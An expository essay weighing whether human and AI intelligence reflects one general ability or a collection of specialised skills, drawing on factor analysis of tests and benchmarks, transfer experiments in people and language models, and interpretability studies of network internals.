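According to process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, each test requires some specialised processes and some general ones, such as holding information in mind and ignoring distractions. The general processes are used in far more tests, and they act as bottlenecks, so someone who loses track of a problem halfway through will fail it however good their arithmetic is. The multiple-demand network is an obvious place to look for these processes. The theory is consistent with a brain that combines specialised systems with a general system that coordinates them.

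Correlations between people can't show which explanation is right, and they reflect only what differs from person to person. If everyone had the same excellent general learning procedure, it would produce most of their ability in every domain but contribute nothing to the correlations.

### One factor in AI benchmarks

The same statistics can be applied to language models by replacing people with models and mental tests with benchmarks, the field's standard tests. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) and found that one factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation. They thought the figure was probably inflated because the benchmarks were similar, and they declined to call the factor general intelligence. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports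 75 percent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer found 90 percent on five benchmarks, but only 19 models had been tested on all five.

Studies have found different numbers of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one research team found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), and attributes such conflicting results to the choice of models and tests.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a single factor to compare models that have never taken the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind its Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is:

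score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50 percent on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On Ho and colleagues' scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, GPT-4 should score about 31 percent and GPT-5 about 79 percent.

A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the predictions match the real scores as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models tested on both easy and hard benchmarks make it possible to place an old model tested only on easy ones on the same scale as a new model tested only on hard ones. The index now uses 41 benchmarks. Its units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

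The method assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues say is "of course not the case". We therefore can't cite the index itself as evidence for a general ability, but we can check how well its predictions fit. On average, the predictions account for 81 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The errors follow a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted at fixing software and worse at identifying places from photographs. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that the software advantage had lasted through most generations of Claude, while the weakness in mathematics might be shrinking.

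A strong common factor could arise without any transfer. Suppose several companies each sell a package of three unrelated programs, which play chess, plan delivery routes and recognise faces. Richer companies have better versions of all three, and every company improves all three each year. One factor would then explain almost all the differences between packages, even though improving the chess program would do nothing for the other two.

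Real language models differ in much the same way. Newer and larger ones have had more computation and more data of every kind. Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time by subtracting the score that a straight-line trend would predict for each model's release date. The factor's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, so time doesn't explain most of it. But models released on the same day can still differ greatly in size and budget, and most have learned from similar internet text.

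Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes the two possibilities as a "deep" world, where one underlying ability governs everything, and a "contingent" world, where developers work separately on each ability because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look nearly the same in both. The first factor captured about half the variation in scores. A much weaker second factor, barely distinguishable from noise, identified models that were good at long computer tasks but bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The highest scorers on it were all versions of Claude. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on software and its models hadn't become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product.

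### Does AI ability lie on one line?

Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no single scale can rank minds. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a vast number of possible goals and environments, and any way of listing and weighing them is arbitrary, because there is always another set of weights that is just as reasonable and gives a very different ranking.

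Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines superhuman abilities with failures that few people would make. An image classifier can recognise thousands of objects and then mislabel a photograph after changes too small for a person to see. They argue that such failures don't show that the system understands nothing, as critics often conclude, since people fall for optical illusions and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. They also warn against inferring broad ability from an AI's high score on an IQ test, since the evidence linking IQ to other abilities comes only from studies of humans.

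How much the weights matter depends on the profiles we compare. Suppose one solver scores 90 at chess and 80 at recognising faces, and another scores 50 and 40. The first wins under any weights. If they instead score 90 and 40 against 60 and 75, the second wins when the two tasks count equally, and the first wins when chess counts double. Successive generations of language models mostly resemble the first pair, which is why an index can rank them, while AI and people resemble the second. The Epoch index doesn't contradict Chilson and Schwitzgebel, because it measures how difficult benchmarks are for AI models, not for people.

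A single learner that had seen a billion chess positions and a hundred faces would also have very uneven abilities, so uneven abilities are not evidence for an ensemble.

### Training people

Researchers can test for transfer directly by teaching one group a skill, giving another group something else to do, and comparing how much each improves on other tasks. Psychologists call an improvement near transfer when the other task closely resembles the training, and far transfer when it doesn't. They measure effects in standard deviations. An effect of 0.5 would lift someone from the 50th percentile to the 69th.

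In 2016, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined the results of many such experiments and found that chess lessons improved children's academic and cognitive scores by an average of 0.34 standard deviations. But few of the studies gave the comparison group another engaging activity, so excitement about something new could explain the gain. John Jerrim and colleagues ran a much better test in 100 English primary schools, some of which gave pupils 30 hours of chess lessons. A year later, the lessons had made no difference to the pupils' mathematics results.

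Music lessons have a similar record. Sala and Gobet's 2020 analysis of 54 studies found an average effect of 0.18, but the effect was about zero in studies that randomly assigned children to music lessons or a different activity. Emmanuel Bigand and Barbara Tillmann reanalysed the data and argued that a small benefit remained.

Working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, is a better test of the single-optimiser view than chess or music because nearly all reasoning seems to need it. Sala and Gobet's 2017 analysis of working memory training in children found an effect size of 0.46 on other memory tasks but only 0.12 on skills such as mathematics and reasoning. In 2019 they and their colleagues pooled 14 earlier meta-analyses of cognitive training, with about 22,000 participants. After they allowed for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results,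 the training had no effect on skills unlike those trained.

In a 1980 study by Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon, a student practised repeating lists of digits for some 230 hours. He went from seven digits to 79, mainly by treating groups of digits as running times, since he was a keen runner. His limit for letters stayed at about six, which suggests that he had learned a skill specific to digits without increasing his general memory capacity.

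Schooling seems to raise IQ, but this may be because it trains many skills at once, without much transfer between them. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people in 2018 and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by one to five points. An earlier study by Ritchie and others supported the explanation that schooling trains separate skills. Among people who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and a wider set of tests at about 70, more education was associated with better scores on particular tests but not with a higher general factor.

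The evidence from people is therefore hard to reconcile with the view that practice in one domain improves a general problem-solver. It is easier to reconcile with the view that people have one general learning procedure, which practice supplies with knowledge but doesn't improve.

### Training language models on one subject

Researchers can control a language model's training far more closely than a child's. They train copies of one model on a differentSubject each, then test every copy on all subjects. Most recent experiments use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to correct answers.

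Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, checked more than 20 public models that were good at mathematics and found that many were no better, or were worse, at other things. They then trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems alone, some by reinforcement learning and others by having them imitate a stronger model's written solutions. Qwen3-14B-Base is a "base" model from Alibaba, which means it has learned to predict text but has not been trained further to be helpful or to reason. The table gives average scores in percent.

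| Training | Mathematics | Science, code, planning and medicine | Conversation, instructions and similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Reinforcement | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |
| Imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |

Training on the same mathematics problems could help or harm a model's performance in other domains, depending on the learning method. Reinforcement learning improved the model's results both in reasoning and outside it, while imitation made its results outside reasoning much worse. On a test of following instructions, the imitating model's score fell from 69.2 to 42.3. Huan and colleagues found that imitation had also changed the model's internal activity and word choice much more than reinforcement had.

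The gain in other kinds of reasoning is less impressive than it looks, because about two thirds of it came from a single planning test. The base model scored 10.7 percent on that test, and both methods raised the score above 65. The base model may have been bad at giving answers in a form that could be marked.

Experiments from 2026 further suggest that the training brought out abilities that were already there. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained a smaller base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects. The logic problems were about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. The table shows the gain in percentage points on each test.

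| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on puzzles about liars improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics problems did, though the puzzles can't have taught it algebra. Yang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a great deal of mathematics in its original training text, and that almost any practice at reasoning helped it use what it knew. It had probably seen far fewer puzzles, and only practice on puzzles made it much better at them.

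Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, got a similar result with the same base model. Training on mathematics raised its score on a programming test from 58.5 to 82.9 percent, although the training set contained almost no programming. Training on ordinary conversation, with another model grading the replies, raised its mathematics score from 71.6 to 79.2 percent, while training on mathematics raised it to 79.8. Training on only 1,000 questions was enough to produce most of the gain in mathematics and programming. The share of mathematics answers with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6 to about 20 percent, so better formatting wasn't the main cause of the improvement.

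If a first round of training mostly brings out a general habit of careful reasoning, later rounds should transfer less. The evidence roughly fits this. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) started from a small model that had already learned to reason by imitating a larger one. Training it on 40,000 mathematics problems raised its mathematics scores by 3.1 points and lowered its scores elsewhere by 1.8. With a Llama model that lacked this preparation, mathematics rose by 6.5 points and the rest by 1.4. *CARE-RL* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-4B, the finished version of the base model the other teams used, raised mathematics from 53.5 to 61.7 but lowered conversation and instruction-following by about one point each.

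Hu and colleagues also compared 18 public models with the versions they came from. On average, reinforcement learning had raised scores by 2.9 points in the subjects it covered and lowered them by 3.2 points elsewhere. But the results varied too widely for these averages to support a general law. Two of the models were trained with the same method, on programming, and differed mainly in size. Outside programming, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 23 points and the 14-billion-parameter model gained 24.

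Transfer also depends on the training subject. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied six subjects in *Transferability for General Reasoning* and found that training on tables raised scores on simulation problems by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics raised them by only 5.0. Mathematics was among the least useful subjects for improving the others, although developers use it most. In *Gym-V* (2026), which tested visual tasks, training on geometry transferred least and lowered some other scores. The paper's proposed explanation is that a model can learn a default strategy that works in one task but is wrong in another.

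### When subjects help or hinder each other

A short calculation explains how one subject can help another or harm it. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers it has learned, in the direction that reduces its error fastest. This direction is the gradient, with its sign reversed. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients for two subjects, a small training step of size η on the first changes the error on the second by approximately:

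−η × (g₁ · g₂)

The dot product g₁ · g₂ multiplies the matching entries and adds the results. In a model with two parameters, the gradients might be (2, 1) for mathematics, (1, 2) for code and (1, −3) for science. The dot product for mathematics and code is 2 + 2 = 4, so training on one reduces the error on the other. For mathematics and science it is 2 − 3 = −1, so training on one increases the error on the other. Yang, Liu and colleagues used this calculation to choose which subject to train on next, favouring those whose gradients aligned with the rest. This raised average accuracy by 1.6 to 2.8 points over the other selection methods they tried.

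Goldfeder and colleagues argued that specialists usually beat generalists, partly because tasks interfere with one another. The experiments with mixed training only partly support this. In *One Step, One Lead* (2026), a model trained on four subjects together did worse in some of them than models trained on each subject alone. Yang, Wang and colleagues found a more favourable balance. Their model trained on mathematics, science and logic together scored slightly lower than a separate specialist in mathematics (80.4 percent against 82.8), but higher than the specialists in science (40.0 against 38.3) and logic (95.4 against 88.1).

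*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared the model with mixed training to the mathematics specialist on 30 individual competition problems, with 64 attempts at each. The mixed model did better on 16 problems, worse on 11 and the same on three. This suggests that sharing and interference both occur, and that neither consistently outweighs the other. These experiments used small models, mostly with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and interference might be milder in a much larger model with more capacity to keep subjects separate.

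### Learning faster is a different kind of transfer

Nearly all these studies test whether training in one domain immediately improves scores in another. A maker of specialists could fail that test and still be very general. If our three-job solver has learned chess and delivery routes but has never seen a face, it will be very bad at recognising faces at first. How general it is depends on whether it then needs 1,000 photographs or 100,000 to become good at it. A single optimiser that had improved should do better in a new domain from the start and also learn faster, whereas an improved maker of specialists need only learn faster.

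Animals can learn to learn in this sense. In 1949 Harry Harlow gave monkeys hundreds of problems in which food lay under one of two objects, with a new pair of objects for each problem. At first the monkeys needed many tries to learn which object hid the food. By the end they usually knew after one try, though that first try was still a guess. They had become better at acquiring narrow skills, but only for this one family of problems.

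There is some evidence for this in people too. In 2021 Ru-Yuan Zhang, Daphne Bavelier and colleagues had volunteers play 45 hours of either action video games or slower ones. The action group then improved faster at new perception and working memory tasks. Testing them only at the start of those tasks could have missed most of the benefit.

For language models, the clearest measurements are of how much their initial training on text helps them learn something else. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Danny Hernandez and colleagues at OpenAI compared models that learned the programming language Python from scratch with models that had first been trained on ordinary text. They measured the benefit of the text training as the extra amount of Python that a model trained from scratch would have needed to do equally well. For a small model with only 300,000 characters of Python to learn from,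 the benefit was equivalent to hundreds of times that amount. It also grew with the size of the model, by a factor of about 2.4 for each tenfold increase. But when there was plenty of Python, a small model trained on text first could do slightly worse than one trained from scratch.

Broad training on text makes a model learn a new domain faster, but it is much less clear that narrow training does. Yang, Wang and colleagues trained their model on one subject and then another, and compared its final score in the second subject with that of a model trained only on the second. Prior training raised the final score by more than one point in two of the 12 pairs they tested, and the largest gain was 2.5 points, when mathematics came before science. It lowered the score by more than one point in five pairs, including a drop of 7.6 points when science came before logic. *Advancing General-Purpose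 Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) describes the same problem as "reasoning rigidity", in which training on one domain limits how much a model can later gain in another.

Final scores are an imperfect measure of learning speed, since a model could learn quickly and still stop at a lower level. A direct test of the maker would vary the number of earlier domains and count how many examples the model then needed to reach a fixed score in a new one. DragonGod's version of the ensemble predicts that this count would fall steadily as the earlier domains became more numerous and more varied, while the first-day score stayed near zero.

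## Do trained neural networks contain one general procedure or many special ones?

Transfer experiments test a network by its answers. Researchers can also examine its internals, since they can read every number in a trained network, change it and see which answers change. Using this approach, known as mechanistic interpretability, they have found both rough rules of thumb and exact algorithms. According to two arguments, enough training on varied problems should also produce a single general core.

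### A search routine that takes any goal

In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, John Wentworth (2022) expects trained networks to contain a core procedure he calls general-purpose search, which takes any problem from a broad range and returns a plan that solves it. The search works in steps, each of which rules out a huge number of plans at once. In Wentworth's example, people planning a trip to the grocery shop find a free hour in the week, pick a shop near wherever they will be, and leave details such as the exact route until later. Listing plans and testing each one, which is how many people picture search, would be hopelessly slow.

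One objection is that such shortcuts, or heuristics, are specialised. Straight-line distance to the destination helps a route planner but is useless for moderating an online debate. Wentworth replies that a general method can produce heuristics as needed. It drops most of a problem's constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses the result to guide work on the full one. For example, if our courier's planner ignores the streets, the shortest way to an address is a straight line, and no road route can be shorter. If the planner already has a 7.5 km route, it can discard any alternative that has covered 3 km and is still 5 km from the address in a straight line, because the total would be at least 8 km.

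The routine can also call itself. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can first look for a way to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different destination. A routine that accepts any goal can solve both problems, while one with Seattle built in can't. Wentworth argues that training should therefore favour the general routine. Networks tend towards compact solutions, and if a network has to solve varied problems, one routine that takes the goal as an input needs less room than a separate routine for each goal.

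This last step doesn't account for speed. Search takes many steps in sequence, and a network has a fixed number of layers. Llama3-8B, a language model Meta released in 2024, has 32, so it gets 32 rounds of processing to produce each piece of text. Those layers can run a thousand rules of thumb in parallel, but they are too few for a long search. Models that write out their reasoning avoid this limit and may do part of their search in the text.

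Wentworth's account also leaves room for specialists. He thinks heuristics depend little on the goal but a lot on the environment. Looking for free time first helps a busy person plan a meeting, a holiday or a workout, but it does little for somebody with an empty calendar. A mind that works in several environments must either generate new heuristics in each or store a set for each. If it stores them, it is a general planner with specialists, much like a brain whose frontal network coordinates its specialised regions.

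### Is generality all or nothing?

Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, makes the bolder claim that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. Ruthenis compares this to Turing completeness. A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory, while a system that falls just short of Turing completeness can't, however large it grows.

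Ruthenis thinks human thought has crossed a similar threshold. People can reason about any mathematical object, and they can treat many traders as a single market and reason about that. Markets follow different rules from traders, and nobody knows in advance what rules the next level up will follow. So a mind in a world larger than itself can't rely on ready-made modules and must be able to model anything. Ruthenis adds that a system could cross the threshold without much visible effect at first, if its general component had little computing power or the rest of the system often overrode it.

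Ruthenis put the language models of the time below the threshold. If the prompt said that vulpnftj = −1, they could work out 3 + vulpnftj, although they had probably never seen that name used for a variable. Ruthenis imagines that they do this with a tree of modules. A low-level module stores a variable's name and value, a higher one solves equations, and one near the top does mathematics in general. In this picture, the model can put new details from the prompt into its existing modules, but only training can add new ones.

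The analogy with Turing completeness is weaker than it looks, because a system can be Turing-complete and still be very inefficient. The Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have, is Turing-complete but impractical for a task such as planning deliveries. Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence requires efficiency, which comes in degrees. A universal system can also be an ensemble of narrow programs. A laptop, for example, is a universal machine apart from its finite memory, and it runs one program to play chess and another to recognise faces.

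Language models also contain at least one mechanism that works on material they have never seen. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. They form quite suddenly in training and work on nonsense words as well as ordinary ones. They are far too simple to be a general intelligence, but they are useful in every domain where patterns repeat.

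The premise about people is open to doubt too. Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, describes human expertise as an archipelago of separate skills. He cites a 1980 experiment by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, who asked people how to destroy a tumour with rays that would harm healthy tissue at full strength. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had just read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads. When the story came up only as part of a memory task, 3 of 15 people found the answer, but everyone found it in another version where the experimenters told them to use the story as a hint.

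Kilov also cites a study of bridge in which arbitrary rule changes gave experts more trouble than novices. He concludes that if people count as generally intelligent, a machine made of millions of specialised modules should too. But the tumour experiment partly supports Ruthenis, because once people knew which story mattered, they could apply its idea from warfare to medicine. Their difficulty was in finding the idea.

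### How language models do sums

Arithmetic is a good test case because it has short, exact algorithms, such as the column methods children learn. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such an algorithm in four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters and didn't find one.

Researchers gave Llama3-8B a sum such as 226 − 68 and replaced the activity of one part of the network with that part's activity on a different sum, such as 21 + 17. If this made the model less likely to answer 158, the part mattered. The parts they identified this way accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance on the four basic operations. In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5 percent, were enough.

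Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One became active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it made answers in that range a little more likely. Others responded to features such as an even first number. The team could sort 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into types like these. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that fitted its pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent. The model could still solve many of these problems because several types contribute to every answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination of types a "bag of heuristics".

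A few such rules can together identify a single answer. Suppose one rule favours answers from 150 to 179, another favours answers that end in 8, and a third favours answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 satisfies all three. With 34 ranges, ten last digits and three remainders, 47 rules would be enough to single out every whole number from 0 to 1,000. A set that orderly would deserve to be called an algorithm, but the model's actual rules overlap, and some fail to respond to sums they should cover. When the model got a sum wrong, it usually had many relevant neurons, but their combined effect favoured the right answer too weakly.

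Other researchers have described the same ability as more orderly. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also examined. They found that the models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them partly by rotation. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. One group of parts computed the approximate size of the answer, and another computed its last digit, 5. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) reports that different operations and kinds of input share a numerical frame.

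The many parts of the bag of heuristics all work within one domain, so they don't directly support DragonGod's view. About 45 percent of the important neurons for each operation served only that operation, and the rest also served another. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the part that adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 also became active when the model had to work out the year of a journal's 36th volume. Such a part computes something very narrow but is useful in many domains, and DragonGod's account of narrow optimisers leaves out this combination.

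The results may also depend on how a model reads numbers. Llama3-8B reads 226 as a single symbol, which makes column arithmetic awkward. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models reading one digit at a time might work differently.

### Legal moves and planetary orbits

Researchers have found similar shortcuts in OthelloGPT, a network trained on the board game Othello, in which players trap and flip each other's discs. The network learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without seeing a board. Kenneth Li and colleagues could still read the position of the discs from its internal activity, which suggested that it had built a model of the game. In 2024 a group on LessWrong found that it relied on many small rules, each for a particular pattern of moves and squares.

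Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, devised a test of whether a network uses such a model when it learns something new. They gave each Othello position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network on a small set of examples. Then they checked whether it gave the same label to different sequences of moves that lead to the same position. A transformer that had learned from 20 million games scored 0.70 out of 1, and one with no such training scored 0.71. Four other network designs improved on this measure after training on games, but all five got worse at telling different positions apart.

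When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to draw the board, the networks often drew boards that were wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had learned enough about the position to predict legal moves, which was all their original training required.

The team's experiment with planets used a world governed by a very short law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, given as lists of positions. Its predictions of the next positions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its force predictions.

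Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. In five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, all wrong. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, and three left out distance. With a comparison model that received the true masses, speeds and positions, the search found Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned piecemeal heuristics instead of one law.

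Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace much of this failure to the form of the data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated code, so the network had to learn from examples which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave their network plain coordinates and added noise to its inputs during training so that it could recover from small errors. They also simplified the problem to one planet and a sun of fixed mass.

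What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it was given. With the last 100, it fitted a curve to the whole orbit, as Kepler did, and its internal activity encoded the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly but the force only approximately. With just the last two, it worked out the force at each moment, as Newton did, and encoded the force almost perfectly but the ellipse only approximately.

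Each of these is a single procedure that covers every orbit in the data, so a network can fail to learn Newton's law without being a bag of heuristics. The curve-fitting network made more accurate long-range predictions, so training didn't favour Newton's law until the researchers took away the long history that curve-fitting needs. But Liu and colleagues showed only that the network encodes these quantities, and a network needn't use everything it encodes. Vafa and colleagues designed their test to address that problem.

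### Exact algorithms and planning ahead

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found the exact algorithm a small network had learned for modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, in this case one with 113 hours. They had trained the network, a transformer with a single layer, on 30 percent of the possible sums. It turned the numbers into angles and added the angles using trigonometry.

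On an ordinary clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 7 is at 210. The total is 480 degrees, one full turn plus 120, which points to 4. The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the total. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.87, which is too close to tell them apart reliably. The network therefore repeats the calculation with several hands that turn at different speeds and adds up the scores. If our clock had a second hand that turned five times as fast, the right answer would score 2 and no other answer would score more than 1.

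The network memorised its examples first and learned to do new sums only after much more training. Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that networks of different designs all learn versions of one abstract algorithm for modular addition. Training can evidently find a compact procedure when one exists. But this network was trained only on modular addition, and it went through the same 3,800 or so examples thousands of times. Sums appear only occasionally in a language model's training text, so a rough set of rules may be good enough.

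Planning is closer to what Wentworth had in mind. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the neural network in Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess program. The full program searches through lines of play, but they tested the network alone, which suggests a move in one pass. On difficult puzzles, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92 percent accuracy. Disturbing the activity on the square where that later move would land made the network's choice of first move unusually worse, so the network was using the information.

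In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and a careless push can leave a box permanently stuck. Some networks that learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in planning routine, solve more levels if they get extra processing steps before they move. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that one of them walks in circles on hard levels, which gives it those extra steps. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues found plans for the boxes inside such a network. The network extended these plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the researchers altered a plan, the network's moves changed to match.

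These networks plan, but only in chess or box-pushing puzzles. General-purpose search would have to accept new goals, and Lindsey and colleagues found an example of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the model represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it began the second line, then wrote the line to lead up to that word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and inserted "green", the model wrote a line that ended in "green". The same planning process had accepted a new target, though the target was only the last word of a line. The team's methods gave satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so such models may do much more or much less planning than anyone has traced.

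### How separate skills add up to a smooth curve

Language models' average error falls smoothly along a power law as developers make the models larger. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows how a large collection of separate skills could produce this curve, so the curve alone doesn't establish that the models have a single ability that steadily improves.

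They assume that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, such as a fact or a small algorithm, and that a network either has a piece or lacks it. They call these pieces quanta. The network learns the most frequently useful ones first, and the chance that a random prediction needs the kth piece falls as a power of k:

pₖ = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive number, and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k, which makes the chances add up to 1. Suppose the network's error is b on predictions that need a missing piece and a smaller amount, a, on the rest. After learning n pieces, its average error is:

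L(n) = a + (b − a)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …) ≈ a + constant × n^(−α)

If α is 1, the chance that a prediction needs the kth most useful skill is proportional to 1/k², and the most useful skill covers 61 percent of predictions. The share that needs an unlearned skill is about 5.8 percent after ten skills, 0.6 percent after 100 and 0.06 percent after 1,000. The network learns each skill abruptly, but the later ones matter so little individually that overall improvement looks smooth.

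Learning rare skills also takes a lot of data. If the network has to see 100 examples of a skill to learn it, a training set needs about 16,000 examples in total to teach the tenth skill and 1.6 million to teach the hundredth. Real language is harder still. Michaud and colleagues measured an α of only 0.083 for Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI. In their theory, halving the reducible part of the error at that rate would take roughly 4,200 times as many skills.

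The theory worked well on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to compute whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of ones. Networks learned the subtasks abruptly and roughly in order of frequency, while the average error fell smoothly.

The evidence from real text is much weaker. Most predictions improved gradually over several model sizes, which fits the theory only if each prediction depends on several skills. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 of a small model's predictions and grouped those that would change its parameters in similar ways. Some groups made sense as skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.24, against a predicted −1.08, but the uncertainty was at least 0.2.

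*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that groups found this way often match no recognisable skill, and that the theory usually treats skills as independent although some depend on others. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory also tends to underestimate how quickly error falls as training continues. That paper's "Domino" model, in which skills form one after another, seems to fit published results better in this respect. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses the original theory, deriving a formula in which model size and the amount of distinct data jointly limit how many skills a network can learn.

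Smooth, power-law progress isn't evidence for either a single ability or an ensemble, because theories with separate skills and theories without them both predict it. The quantisation model also allows skills to be broad. In the model, networks learn skills in order of how often they help, so skills that help in many domains, such as induction, should tend to come early and specialist knowledge late. A network that fitted the theory could have a core of broad skills and a very long tail of narrow ones.

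### Networks with built-in experts

Some developers divide a network into parts on purpose. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain several alternative blocks of neurons, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each piece of text. Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released in December 2023, has eight experts per layer and uses two at a time:

output = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x)

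Here x is the input, E₁ and E₂ are the experts with the highest router scores, and g₁ and g₂ are weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The main purpose of using only some of the experts is to save computation. Mixtral has 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion for each piece of text, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses 37 billion out of 671 billion.

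This design resembles DragonGod's ensemble with a selector, but Mistral's researchers found that a text's subject made little difference to which experts handled it. Biology and philosophy texts used the experts in similar proportions. The clearer patterns concerned form. For example, the word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert.

One likely reason is that developers usually train the router to send about the same amount of text to each expert. An expert that handled all the code would be overloaded whenever a batch of code came in and idle the rest of the time. Other designs do produce subject specialists. In 2024 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues reported that OLMoE, which has 64 small experts per layer, used some of them far more for scientific papers or code than for other text.

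Even in OLMoE, text on every subject passes through the same parts that move information between words, and an expert performs only one stage of a calculation that runs through many layers. DragonGod expects a general solver to create specialists for new domains, but the router can't create new experts. In these models, as in ordinary networks, new specialists come from training.

### A short recipe for a large collection

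The rule that trains a network contains none of these parts, and it adjusts the parameters in the same way whether the examples concern chess, biology or sums. Nikankin and colleagues traced part of this process in Pythia-6.9B, using copies of the model that EleutherAI had published from different stages of training. Between steps 23,000 and 143,000, training gradually built the model's arithmetic heuristics. Switching off the 25 neurons per layer most relevant to a sum brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so there was no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier, neater method.

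Trained neural networks are good evidence that one simple training rule can build skills in many domains, given a suitable design and enough data. The resulting network looks more like a large collection of parts, some narrow and some widely shared, than one general procedure. A training program can fit in one short file, like Karpathy's microgpt, while the parameters of Llama3-8B take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

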